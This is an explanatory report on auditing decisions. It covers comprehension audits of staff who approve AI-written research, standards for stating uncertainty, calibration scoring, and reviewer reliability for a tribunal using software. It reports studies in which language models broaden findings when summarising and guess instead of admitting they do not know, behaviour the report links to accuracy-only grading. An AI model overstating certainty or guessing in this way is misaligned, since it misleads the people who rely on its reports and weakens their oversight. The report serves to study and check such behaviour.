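A person can approve something slowly and document the approval well without understanding what they approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes checking whether approvers understand by asking them. The paper is concerned with companies where AI now writes most of the code. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result, whether or not the person understood it.

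In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it in secret. They call in the people responsible at short notice, so nobody has time to cram. The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The staff can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. They must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails, and at least one of them must understand each important part. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field can.

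The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the staff had fixed the gap, but no individual should face discipline. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

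The proposal has not been tested. Bodkin and colleagues expect that people would check more if they knew an audit might come, and cite an older experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions were less prone to automation bias. The main difficulty is judging what somebody knew at the time, since a quick learner who hadn't understood the work could catch up afterwards. The auditors would therefore ask for notes from the period and question people on points they might not expect. Nervous people and those working in a second language might also do worse than they deserve.

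The tribunal could use a shorter version. An auditor could spend 20 minutes with one member within a few days of a decision, before the member forgets the case, and ask what the strongest evidence for the losing side was and where it appears in the file. A member who can repeat the summary but can't name anything outside it probably hasn't reviewed the software's work.

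## Checking how uncertainty was stated and passed on

A panel member who has read the whole file can still give others a false idea of how sure anyone was. To check for this, an auditor has to separate the probability of a claim from confidence in the evidence behind it.

Suppose a panel hears two cases and in each puts the chance that the appellant can walk 50 metres at 60 per cent. In the first, the estimate rests on three recent examinations, some on good days and some on bad ones. In the second, it rests on a sentence in an old letter. A new medical report would barely change the first estimate, but it could move the second to 20 or 95 per cent. The panel can reasonably decide the first case now and ask for more evidence in the second.

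Weak evidence also limits how extreme a probability can sensibly be. In a paper written in 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) gives the example of an analyst judging whether one country will invade another. The analyst can sensibly write that it will "probably" invade and have moderate confidence in that judgment, but calling the invasion "almost certain" with low confidence makes no sense.

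### Three working standards

US intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, an ODNI directive that defines seven bands of probability, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence. But the directive doesn't define the confidence levels. The National Intelligence University found that all agencies based these levels mainly on the quality of their sources, while some also counted assumptions or considered how hard the question was. Most reports seemed to end up at "moderate". Senior readers had complained about the confusion before the rule on separate sentences came in, and the confusion continued afterwards.

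The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, set rules for stating uncertainty in its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to judge their confidence on a five-step scale without numbers. They add a likelihood such as "very likely" only if they can support a probability, which normally requires high confidence. Authors who don't know may not write "about as likely as not", because that term means a probability of 33 to 66 per cent.

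GRADE, the system that many medical guideline committees use, rates only the evidence (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, *GRADE*, 2008). Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers lower the rating, to "very low" at worst, for flawed studies, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, evidence about different patients or treatments, and signs that some results went unpublished. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

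Each outcome gets its own rating, so the evidence that a drug relieves pain can be rated high while the evidence about a rare side effect is rated low. Guyatt and colleagues define "high" as meaning that further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2016) tested a similar idea and found that evidence grades did not predict well whether effect estimates would remain stable (*The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*).

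| | ICD 203 | IPCC | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim | Seven bands | Seven main bands, which overlap | No scale |
| Strength of the evidence | Confidence levels, undefined | Evidence, agreement and confidence | Four defined levels |
| Where it fits best | A forecast of one event | A finding drawn from many studies | The effect of a treatment |

The same word can mean different things under different standards. The table below uses the narrowest main term that fits each figure.

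| Probability | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 40% | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
| 60% | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 85% | Very likely | Likely |
| 97% | Almost certain | Very likely |

A tribunal that takes evidence from doctors, statisticians and its own software will receive statements of uncertainty in all these vocabularies at once. It should ask for a number alongside each verbal expression of uncertainty, and for a sentence explaining what the number is based on.

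### The review of the IPCC

The IPCC wrote its rules after the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, reviewed its processes. The IPCC's 2007 assessment had wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. *Climate change assessments* (InterAcademy Council, 2010) examined how the IPCC had let this error through and how it handled uncertainty in general.

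The IPCC had kept every reviewer's comment and every reply, so the InterAcademy Council could follow the glacier claim through the drafts. One reviewer had noticed that, according to the next sentence, 100,000 square kilometres of glacier would remain in 2035. The authors wrote in a note on that comment that they had "missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer pointed to research showing that some of the glaciers were growing, and the authors replied that they couldn't get hold of it. The IPCC published the claim unchanged. The Council blamed the authors for not considering the comments carefully and the review editors for not making them do so.

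Elsewhere, authors had expressed "high confidence" in claims supported by little evidence. The claim that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall "by up to 50%" by 2020 rested on a few unpublished studies. The words "up to" also made it almost impossible to refute, since a fall of 1 per cent would satisfy it. Many of the 71 conclusions about future impacts in one summary gave no date or level of warming. Very high confidence can be justified when a claim is vague enough, even though the claim tells the reader almost nothing.

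The Council also couldn't tell whose judgment many of the ratings represented. It noted that caveats in the full reports were missing from the short summaries for policymakers, the part ministers are most likely to read.

The IPCC changed its rules within months. Authors must now give a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. "High confidence" used to mean about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, but the new confidence scale has no numbers, so authors can no longer use it to attach a probability to a vague statement. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) matches each change to one of the Council's recommendations. The IPCC kept its overlapping likelihood bands, which the Council had criticised, so an event with a 55 per cent chance can still be described as both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not".

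### The review of the Bank of England

For many years the Bank of England published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which shaded bands spread out around a central line to show the range of likely outcomes. After inflation rose far above the forecasts, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), drew on about 60 interviews and on meetings where staff and policymakers argued over a forecast.

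The Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and outside forecasters. Bernanke therefore didn't treat the errors as proof of a bad process. He found faults by looking at how the forecasts were made. Some software was out of date. Staff built each forecast by making small changes to the last one, and used judgment to cover up problems in the models, which could make them slower to recognize that the economy had changed.

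Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England drop its fan charts, which he thought had weak foundations, gave readers little information and got little public attention. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios instead, with a discussion of the risks and a record of its past errors. The Bank committed to act on all 12 of his recommendations (Bank of England, 2024).

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) came out of that commitment and demonstrates a useful method. Inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above forecasts from mid-2021. Staff estimated what the forecasts would have been if they had known later energy prices. Energy explained about half of the error, and other global factors explained most of the rest. These shocks didn't fully explain why inflation then stayed high, or why the Bank's medium-term forecasts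 for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low. Repeated errors in the same direction are much better evidence of a fault in the process than a single large error, which may be bad luck.

The Bank has also changed what its central forecast means. It used to represent the "best collective judgement" of the committee that sets interest rates, and is now a baseline that a majority finds reasonable. In April 2026 the committee published three scenarios and no central forecast. In *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) argued that scenarios can't replace a view of what is most likely, and defended the fan chart because it at least showed a range of plausible outcomes. The Bank of England's July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) refers to a central projection as well as scenarios.

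Taylor has the better argument from an auditor's point of view. If a committee publishes three scenarios without saying how likely each one is, nobody can later check whether it understood the odds.

### Calibration and the Brier score

To check calibration, an auditor compares stated probabilities with how often the claims prove true. The Brier score, which the forecasting tournament used, puts a number on the errors. For each claim, the auditor takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the claim proved true or 0 if it proved false, and squares the result. The score is the average, and lower is better. (The tournament counted every possible outcome of each question, which doubles the figures for yes-or-no questions.)

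Suppose an adviser makes ten claims and seven prove true. If the adviser said 90 per cent each time, the score is:

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.25

If the adviser said 70 per cent each time, it is:

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21

The overconfident adviser was right about most things but scored no better than someone who said 50 per cent every time, who would also score 0.25.

An adviser who says 70 per cent about every claim can be well calibrated and still not help the committee decide which claims to doubt. Suppose 70 of 100 claims prove true. A colleague who rates half of them 90 per cent likely and half 50 per cent, and is right about both rates, gets a Brier score of 0.17, compared with the adviser's 0.21 (lower is better). Scores also depend on the questions. If an event happens in 5 per cent of cases, anyone who says "5 per cent" every time will score about 0.05 without reading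 any files. An auditor should therefore compare people or programs only on the same cases.

Ten claims are too few to judge an adviser. One whose 90 per cent claims prove true 90 per cent of the time in the long run will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7 per cent of the time. The table shows roughly how many 90 per cent claims an auditor needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting overconfidence at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

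| Share of "90 per cent" claims that really prove true | Claims needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 25 |
| 80% | 85 |
| 85% | 315 |

These numbers apply to each level of probability separately, so checking all seven bands of ICD 203 could take several hundred claims. A committee that makes ten decisions a year can reach that total sooner by putting probabilities on smaller claims, such as whether a project will recruit its staff by June. Eight such claims per decision would give 80 a year, though they would provide less evidence than 80 unrelated claims because a project that misses one target will probably miss others.

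Probability terms that cover a broad range are harder to test. The IPCC defines "likely" as 66 to 100 per cent, so an author whose "likely" statements prove true 99 per cent of the time has kept to the definition. Under ICD 203, where "likely" stops at 80 per cent, the same author would have been too cautious.

### When nobody learns the truth

The tribunal will never learn for certain how far most of its appellants could walk on the day of the decision, but it can still test some of the software's probabilities. Staff can check claims about the file itself by reading it. If the software gives a score of 0.9 to "this file contains a hospital report on mobility", they can read a sample of files with that score and see whether about 90% contain such a report. The tribunal can also use closed cases in which later evidence settled how far the appellant could walk, although those cases won't be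 typical.

For the rest, several experts could judge the same files independently, and the auditor could compare the panel's probabilities with theirs. The auditor should report the result as agreement with the experts, who may all have made the same mistake.

The auditor can also look for contradictions. If a member says there is a 70 per cent chance that an appellant qualifies, and a week later says there is a 50 per cent chance that she doesn't, at least one answer is wrong. Consistent answers prove much less, since a person can be consistently overconfident. If none of these checks is possible, the auditor should report that calibration is unknown and rely on whether the stated doubt matches the evidence.

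### Following one claim from score to notice

In the tracing test, the auditor follows a single claim through every document and marks where each caveat disappears. Suppose an appellant's doctor wrote, 14 months before the hearing, that the appellant "can probably manage" a short walk. The tribunal's software now scores and labels claims, as well as searching and summarising.

| Step | What it contains | What has gone |
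|---|---|---|
| Doctor's letter | She "can probably manage" a short walk | Nothing yet |
| Model score | 0.62 that she can walk 50 metres | The letter's age, and the doctor's vague distance |
| Label | "Mobility: supported" | The score, because everything above 0.6 gets this label |
| Summary | "Medical evidence supports an ability to walk 50 metres" | The fact that the evidence is one letter |
| Memo to the panel | "She can walk 50 metres" | The last sign of doubt |
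| Decision | "We find that she can walk 50 metres" | Nothing more |
| Notice | "Your doctor confirmed that you can walk 50 metres" | The fact that this was the panel's conclusion |

Each writer made a small change that might have seemed reasonable, yet the notice contains something the doctor never said.

Decision-makers sometimes have good reason to remove doubt. A tribunal often has to decide whether a fact is more likely than not, and then treats that fact as established. The panel could properly turn a 62 per cent chance into a finding. But its members didn't know about the 62 per cent or the old letter, so they had no reason to ask for a new letter. The auditor should separate caveats that somebody knowingly removed under a rule from caveats that got lost.

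The auditor should also ask what the 0.62 means, because a model's score can look like a probability without being one. If staff read 100 files with scores near 0.62 and find that the claim is right in only 40, the score already overstated the probability before the label was added.

To find out how common such losses are, the auditor can pick hedged statements at random from the source documents and follow them forward. If a caveat has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of the six handovers in the table, about 53 per cent of caveats will reach the notice (0.9⁶). It is also worth tracing firm statements in the notices back to the sources, to catch claims that never appeared there.

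Added caveats also need checking. If a program prints "this summary may contain errors" on every page, the warning doesn't help the panel decide which pages to doubt.

### How current AI systems handle doubt

Language models often drop the limits on a research finding when summarising it. If a paper reports that a drug reduced pain in the patients studied, the summary might state that the drug reduces pain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models broadened the conclusions, and the worst three did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones.

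Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Developers have since replaced most of those models, so the percentages don't describe today's tools. The findings are still a good reason not to assume that an upgrade or an instruction to be accurate has fixed the problem.

*LLM Forensic Evaluation*, by Nias, Aryal and colleagues, reports a more recent test in which people rated 240 model answers to prompts such as whether to engage an approaching ship. The raters generally found the answers plausible and practical but poor at showing their sources and assumptions. They barely agreed on how uncertain an answer seemed, scoring 0.039 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure is shaky because few pairs of raters had scored many of the same answers. Even so, an auditor would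 do better to compare a summary's wording with its source than to ask reviewers how certain the summary sounds.

Sometimes a system should decline to answer, and the ones that Chatrath and colleagues tested did so too rarely. A tribunal's software should separate missing data from real ambiguity, as their test did. Staff can request a missing report, but if two good reports conflict, another search won't help and somebody with medical knowledge has to weigh them.

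Before choosing a supplier, an institution should test how often each model guesses when it lacks the answer. The overall error rate doesn't measure this, because models that guess at different rates can make the same number of errors. If every guess is wrong, a model that can answer 70 of 100 questions and guesses on 60 per cent of the rest gives 18 wrong answers, and so does one that can answer 40 and guesses on 30 per cent of the rest. The test questions should be about real files, because a model may guess more or less often on those than on general knowledge.

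Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. An institution that scores its software on accuracy alone will also reward guessing. The Brier score discourages it by penalising a confident wrong answer more than an honest estimate of 50 per cent.

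### How readers react to stated doubt

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this concern in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, and their trust in the number and its source fell slightly. Vague wording, such as a warning that the true figure could be higher or lower, caused most of the fall. A numerical range had little effect on trust.

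Stating uncertainty can increase trust when people see the results. In Joslyn and LeClerc's *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), participants decided whether to treat roads against ice. Those who received the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who received only a predicted temperature.

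Some loss of trust in AI may be what the institution needs. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions using a search tool whose answers were sometimes wrong. When the tool's answers began with phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still relied on some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

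Readers also misread likelihood terms. The InterAcademy Council cites research in which people took terms like "very likely" to be closer to even odds than the authors intended, and many still misread the terms with the official scale in front of them. Giving the word and the number together worked better. A 10 per cent chance of dying also sounds worse than a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors give both framings.

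An auditor can easily test within the institution whether a memo conveys its writer's uncertainty, by giving 20 panel members the same memo, asking each what probability the writer had in mind, and then asking the writer. If the writer used "likely" to mean 60 per cent and the panel's answers range from 50 to 95, the memo did not convey how uncertain the writer was.

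## Scoring a decision process so that reviewers agree

If one reviewer passes a tribunal file and another fails it, the audit result depends on who read the file. The tribunal therefore needs a scoring sheet for evidence, dissent and uncertainty that different people will fill in the same way. Experiments with such sheets show roughly how hard this is to achieve and how many reviewers a file needs.

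### Writing the sheet

Each item should concern something that a reviewer can point to in the record. Reviewers can disagree about whether a panel "considered the evidence carefully", but they can check the system log to see whether anyone opened the medical letters. *Quality of care assessment in geriatric evaluation and management units*, which describes a form for reviewing hospital charts, recommends that experts set explicit criteria, that the form group items by where the answers are in the record, and that reviewers have space to explain their choices.

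A short sheet for the tribunal might look like this:

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading beyond the summary | No member opened a page that the summary did not cite | One member did | Two or more members did |
| Strongest evidence against the result | The reasons do not mention it | The reasons mention it but not why the panel rejected it | The reasons explain why the panel gave it less weight |
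| Views before the discussion | No member wrote one down | One or two members did | All three did |
| Answer to a recorded objection | Nobody replied | The reply ignores the ground of the objection | The reply deals with the ground |
| Doubt in the source of the main finding | The decision leaves it out | The decision mentions it but not its cause | The decision explains it, or says why the panel treated the fact as established |

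The second item takes some judgment, so reviewers should write down which page they considered the strongest evidence. Otherwise two reviewers could give the same score for different reasons.

Every item also needs a "cannot tell from the record" box. If the members' notes show that nobody objected, the fourth item doesn't apply, but if there are no notes, the reviewer can't tell. Suppose 300 files contain an objection, and 180 show a proper answer, 60 show none and 60 are unclear. The share of unanswered objections is then between 20 and 40 per cent, and the audit should report that range. Leaving out the unclear files would give 25 per cent, which is correct only if objections went unanswered at the same rate in those files as in the rest.

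No item should give points for reaching the right result. The eighth intelligence standard, on accurate judgments, comes close to doing so. An item such as "the panel found the decisive letter" can also reward the result, because a reviewer may know which letter was decisive only from what happened later.

Van Gelder, whose research group has studied the rating scale that ODNI's evaluators use, points out other faults to avoid. The first standard covers both sources and methods, so a grader has no suitable score for a report that describes its sources fully but never mentions its methods. The standards on alternatives and on logic overlap, so a report can lose points twice for the same mistake.

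Adding up the points creates another problem, because a high score on one item can make up for a failure on another. A tribunal panel that never looked beyond the summary could still score 8 out of 10 on the sheet above. The tribunal could instead fail any decision that scores 0 on either of the first two items.

### How far graders of intelligence reports agree

Van Gelder's group, the SWARM project at the University of Melbourne, tested ODNI's rating scale in an experiment published in 2019. Fifteen people graded 64 reports on eight of the nine standards. The group left out the ninth, consistency with earlier analysis, because these reports had no predecessors. Over four days, the graders first trained for two hours, comparing their scores on sample reports until they agreed on how to apply the scale, and then worked alone under supervision.

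The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. Scores differ partly because some reports are better than others, partly because some graders are stricter, and partly because of chance and individual reactions to particular reports. The intraclass correlation is the share of all this variation that comes from the reports:

variation between reports ÷ (variation between reports + variation between graders + leftover variation)

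A value of 1 means the graders agree perfectly. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values from 0.60 to 0.74 are good. The value for a single grader was 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.50), so nearly two-thirds of the variation in one grader's scores was unrelated to the quality of the reports.

Averaging several graders' scores helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has reliability:

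*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For three graders, this gives 3 × 0.366 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.366) = 0.63.

| Graders | Reliability in the experiment | Spearman–Brown prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The formula fits the results well, although it has to match at 15 because both figures come from the same 15 sets of scores. The gaps for small groups are probably there because the researchers averaged their results over every possible group of each size, which lowers the average slightly. By the same formula, reaching 0.8 would take seven graders.

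Improving the sheet can cost much less than adding graders. Graders agreed very little on the item about charts and other visual material. When the researchers dropped it, the reliability of three graders rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost matching that of six graders using the full scale. The tribunal should first try its sheet on a few dozen files and rewrite or remove the items on which reviewers disagree most.

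The graders also said they found it hard to tell "fair" from "good". Some felt the scale rewarded headings and other signs of method more than sound reasoning, and one said a report could score highly without answering the question. A writer who explained a probability badly could lose more points than one who didn't explain it at all, so panels scored this way would learn to write less.

The graders had research degrees in the humanities, or were studying for them, and were used to marking essays, but none were intelligence officers. The reports answered four invented problems that came with all the information needed to solve them. Professional evaluators might agree more because they know the work, or less because real reports are harder to judge. Their procedure also differs, since according to van Gelder two raters discuss a report and agree on its scores, and a third checks the result.

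### What training adds

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, had tested the same scale on postgraduate students in London. In the first experiment, 41 students read the scale and started grading. In the second, 36 others first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on scores for a practice report.

| | No practice | 45 minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|
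| Reliability of three graders, adding up points | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Reliability of three graders, using minimum levels | about 0 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with experts' ratings, adding up points | 0.29 | 0.61 |

Practice probably helps, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The reliability estimate of 0.61 comes from only ten reports, and its confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.89. Marcoci and colleagues chose the second set of reports because they had produced the least agreement in the first experiment, so some improvement was likely by chance alone. Students who practised together then graded the same report, so they may have agreed partly because their group had its own reading of the rules. It is harder to explain their better match with the experts this way.

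Graders agreed more than before on items such as uncertainty and alternatives, but not on sources, logic or accuracy. When three people graded, setting minimum levels was also less reliable than adding up points, perhaps because a disagreement on one item can change the whole result. The tribunal should therefore set minimums only for items that reviewers score consistently, such as what is recorded in the log.

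### How far doctors agree about hospital care

Hospital reviews are closer to a process audit than essay-like reports are, because the reviewer works from a real file. Many of these studies report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two sets of yes-or-no judgments agree beyond what chance would produce:

(actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A Dutch hospital committee reviewed the records of 50 patients who had died a second time, without seeing its earlier conclusions, to judge whether care had caused unintended harm (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018, *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*).

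| | Second review: no harm | Second review: harm |
|---|---|---|
| First review: no harm | 19 | 6 |
| First review: harm | 3 | 22 |

The two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 records, or 82 per cent. The committee found harm in 50 per cent of records the first time and 56 per cent the second, so the reviews would agree by chance on 50 per cent of records (0.50 × 0.56 + 0.50 × 0.44). Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

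Kappa was only 0.32 for whether the harm was preventable. It fell to 0.03 when a different member had studied the record and presented it to the committee, although very few cases were involved. Klein and colleagues think agreement was low because the committee had no strict rules for deciding what counted as preventable.

Reviewers can still disagree after training and with a standard form. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), experienced doctors received a day's training, written guidance and a standard form. When two of them judged whether the same death was probably avoidable, kappa was 0.45. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) found that the reliability of a single review was 0.27 in the British sample and 0.23 in the American one. If a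 single review has a reliability of about 0.25, a hospital would need 12 independent reviews of one death to reach 0.8.

Process seems harder to score than outcomes. In *Peer review of the quality of care*, five measures of patients' outcomes had reliabilities above 0.40, but no measure of process did. Reviewers had trouble telling well-managed cases from badly managed ones, some were consistently harsher than others, and doctors and nurse practitioners applied different standards. *Profiling quality of care* found that reliability also depended on the condition being treated. A single review had a reliability of 0.46 for the care of diabetes or high blood pressure, where research gives clear guidance on good treatment, and 0.16 for acute conditions, where it gives less.

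This supports using concrete items on the tribunal's sheet, but reliability can be low even when reviewers are careful. If all panels work about equally well, their scores have little real variation, so even small reviewer errors will make the intraclass correlation low.

Discussion can make reviewers look more reliable than they are. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, two reviewers agreed on 30 of 35 records before discussion (kappa 0.59) and on all 35 afterward. But a second pair might have discussed the same records and agreed on different answers. Klein and colleagues cite a study that tested this by comparing pairs of reviewers, in which discussion raised kappa only from 0.36 to 0.40. The tribunal should keep each reviewer's first scores and calculate reliability from those.

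### One file or the whole tribunal

An institution can sometimes learn about its work as a whole from reviews that are too unreliable to judge a single case. In *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* (2020), Bion, Aldridge and colleagues had 79 doctors review 4,000 admissions to 20 English hospital trusts, 800 of them twice. One doctor's rating of one patient's care had a reliability of only about 0.1. Using the Spearman–Brown formula, the researchers estimated that the average rating for 50 patients from the same trust would have a reliability of 0.85.

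That use of the formula is questionable, because the formula describes repeated readings of the same file and these were readings of 50 different files. In a second, more convincing calculation, the researchers compared the differences between trusts with those they would expect from random error, and concluded that about 70 per cent of the variation was real. A later review of 23 studies, also led by Manaseki-Holland, estimated that reliably distinguishing between hospitals by their preventable deaths could take 200 to 300 case reviews at each hospital.

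When faults are rare, the total comes out too high even when averaged over many files, because reviewers have far more chances to see a fault that isn't there than to miss a real one. In Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' two samples, about 9 per cent of the individual reviews called a death probably or definitely preventable. After the researchers adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers, the share of deaths in that category fell below 1 per cent. They advise hospitals to stop counting preventable deaths and rate the quality of care instead.

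The tribunal could have the same problem. Suppose that 6 of 300 files contain a serious fault. A reviewer who catches five of them but wrongly flags 4 per cent of the sound files will report about 17 files, nearly three times the true number. A second reviewer should therefore check every serious finding before the tribunal publishes a rate.

### What the reviews cost

If three reviewers each spend two hours on each of 300 files, the audit takes 1,800 hours, or slightly more than one person's working year. If they agree about as well as the graders in Melbourne did, each file's average score will have a reliability of about 0.6. That is enough to compare large groups of files, but not enough to justify disciplining a panel member over a single file.

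*Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, the protocol for the English hospital study, describes a design that takes less reviewer time. One person reviews each file, and a second person reviews a random fifth of them. Files are assigned to reviewers at random so that a strict reviewer doesn't make one hospital look worse than another. For 300 tribunal files, this design would require 360 reviews, or 720 hours. Two more reviews of each of the 17 flagged files would add 68 hours.

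Having two people read the same 60 files measures how consistent the reviewers are, but gives little information about how often they miss a rare fault. If 2 per cent of files contain a missed letter, only about one of the 60 will have one. The auditor can test how often reviewers miss such faults by mixing in some closed files with known faults.

If the tribunal has 1,800 hours for the review and mainly wants to know its overall fault rate, it should have one person read each of 900 files rather than three people read each of 300. This would shrink the margin of error from sampling by about 40 per cent. Three reviewers per file make more sense when somebody will act on the scores of individual files.

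### Whether AI can do the scoring

Some items don't need a reviewer, because a simple program can check the log for facts such as whether anyone opened page 212. It is harder to establish whether a language model can judge the items that call for interpretation. The most detailed recent evidence on this comes from medicine.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested seven AI systems on 300 cases, from admission to discharge. The cases came from a Chinese teaching hospital, an American medical database and a public set of test cases. At each stage, a system saw only the evidence doctors could have had by then and recommended tests, treatment or discharge. An AI judge rated every recommendation. Three people with clinical backgrounds independently rated the recommendations in a sample of cases, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements.

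In 55 per cent of the hospital cases where a system reached an acceptable diagnosis, it had first made at least one recommendation that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figures were 76 per cent for the American cases and 40 per cent for the public ones. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 92 per cent of the hospital cases, but took a potentially harmful step in 35 per cent of those. The most common fault was leaving out something urgent.

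The AI judge was much better at assessing diagnoses than at assessing harm.

| What the judge assessed | Agreement with the clinicians (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Whether the final diagnosis was acceptable | 0.54 |
| Whether a decision was clinically unacceptable | 0.28 |
| Whether a decision was potentially harmful | 0.21 |

It called 50 per cent of decisions potentially harmful, while the clinicians' reference ratings put the figure at 23.5 per cent.

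The clinicians weren't a reliable standard either. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors in a pilot study, their agreement on harm was only 0.16 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. So some of the judge's disagreement with them arises because clinicians themselves differ about harm. But random disagreement would not by itself explain why the judge found harm twice as often.

Adding more AI judges won't necessarily correct such a bias. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of software for children's medicine in which AI judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with physicians. The Spearman–Brown formula would give a panel of such judges high reliability even if they all made the same mistake.

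Kappa can at least help identify a judge that never flags a problem. In another constructed example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, five of 100 medical notes are unsafe. One judge passes every note, while another catches all five unsafe notes but wrongly flags five safe ones. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes, but kappa is 0 for the first judge and 0.64 for the second.

The judge in the trajectory audit was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that the researchers ran locally, and a stronger one might do better. Both the judge and the clinicians also knew the patient's final diagnosis, which could bias either. Withholding the diagnosis would avoid this problem. The researchers tried to prevent it through the judge's instructions, for example by telling the judge not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it.

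An AI judge can still save work if people correct its totals, as Chen and colleagues did. Suppose an AI judge flags half of the tribunal's 10,000 files. Reviewers read random samples from both halves and find a real fault in 40 per cent of the flagged files and 7 per cent of the others. The estimated overall rate is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 7 = 23.5 per cent, although the AI judge flagged 50 per cent. The tribunal gets a usable estimate and a list of files to examine first, but shouldn't treat the AI judge's score as a verdict on any one panel.

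Scorers should give reasons for each low score. Chen and colleagues also tested feedback on 150 of the AI systems' errors. Telling the system only that somebody had rejected its decision fixed 25 per cent of them, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed 74 per cent. People may respond differently, but a panel that receives a 0 without reasons has no more information than the systems that were told only of the rejection.

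### Whether higher scores mean better decisions

Reviewers can agree on a score that doesn't measure what it should, so reliability doesn't establish validity. In Bion and colleagues' study, reviewers counted errors in each patient's care and also rated its overall quality, but the correlation between the two across the 20 hospital trusts was only 0.17. Two of the trusts with the fewest errors were among the three with the worst ratings.

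In *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*, two doctors scored the emergency care of 178 children, and their scores were related to medication errors, which the study measured separately. This is encouraging, but it links one measure of care to another and doesn't show that a well-scored decision is more likely to be right. Marcoci and colleagues say the intelligence standards assume that good reasoning is linked to accurate judgment, but their experiments didn't test that assumption.

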